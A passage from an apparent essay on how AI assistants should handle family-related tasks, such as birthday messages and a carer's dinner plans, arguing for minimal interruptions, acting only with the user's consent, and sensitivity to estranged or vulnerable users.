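A reasonable default would therefore be to complete most tasks without comment and keep any list short and optional. The assistant could ask one question when someone first hands over a recurring task that plainly involves a relative or friend. A one-time task rarely justifies the interruption, unless the remark would also improve the result. This default will miss some losses that a more talkative assistant would catch, but people are more likely to keep reading what the assistant says.

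### Different users, same request

The same request can call for different responses to different users. Suppose a widower asks for a birthday message to his daughter. His wife always wrote the cards, and he has told the assistant that he wants to get better at keeping in touch. The assistant could offer to work on the message with him, which both companies' guidance allows for because he has said he wants to learn. If he is too tired that evening, the assistant could write it for him.

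Suppose a woman who looks after her father, who has dementia, asks an assistant at eleven at night to plan a week of dinners. The assistant should choose meals that take very little work to make and say nothing about the pleasures of cooking together. A 2024 Project Syndicate essay predicted that AI assistants would free carers' time and energy for empathy, creativity and connection. She may prefer to use the time to sleep, and that is a good enough reason to help her.

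The assistant might still offer, at a quieter moment, to ask her brother to take two of the evenings. It shouldn't contact him without her permission. She may have asked him before and had a row about it, or she may know he would make things worse.

The difficult case is a man who avoids his father because his father used to hit him. Every year he sends a two-line birthday message to keep the peace. His request for help writing it looks exactly like one from a busy son who has forgotten to ring. Suggesting that his father would love to hear his voice might usefully nudge the busy son, but it would be painful for this man to read. Even advice to add a shared memory could hurt him.

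Sharing the work, which is harmless for a meal plan, could be dangerous for him as well as painful. If the assistant set up a group birthday message, it might put him in a conversation with his father or reveal a phone number he had kept private.

No assistant can reliably tell these two sons apart from one line of text, so its behavior has to be acceptable to both. It can ask the son in neutral terms whether he would like to write family messages himself. It shouldn't assume that contact is good for him, and it shouldn't involve anyone else unless he says so. If he says no to writing them himself, it should remember that and not ask why.
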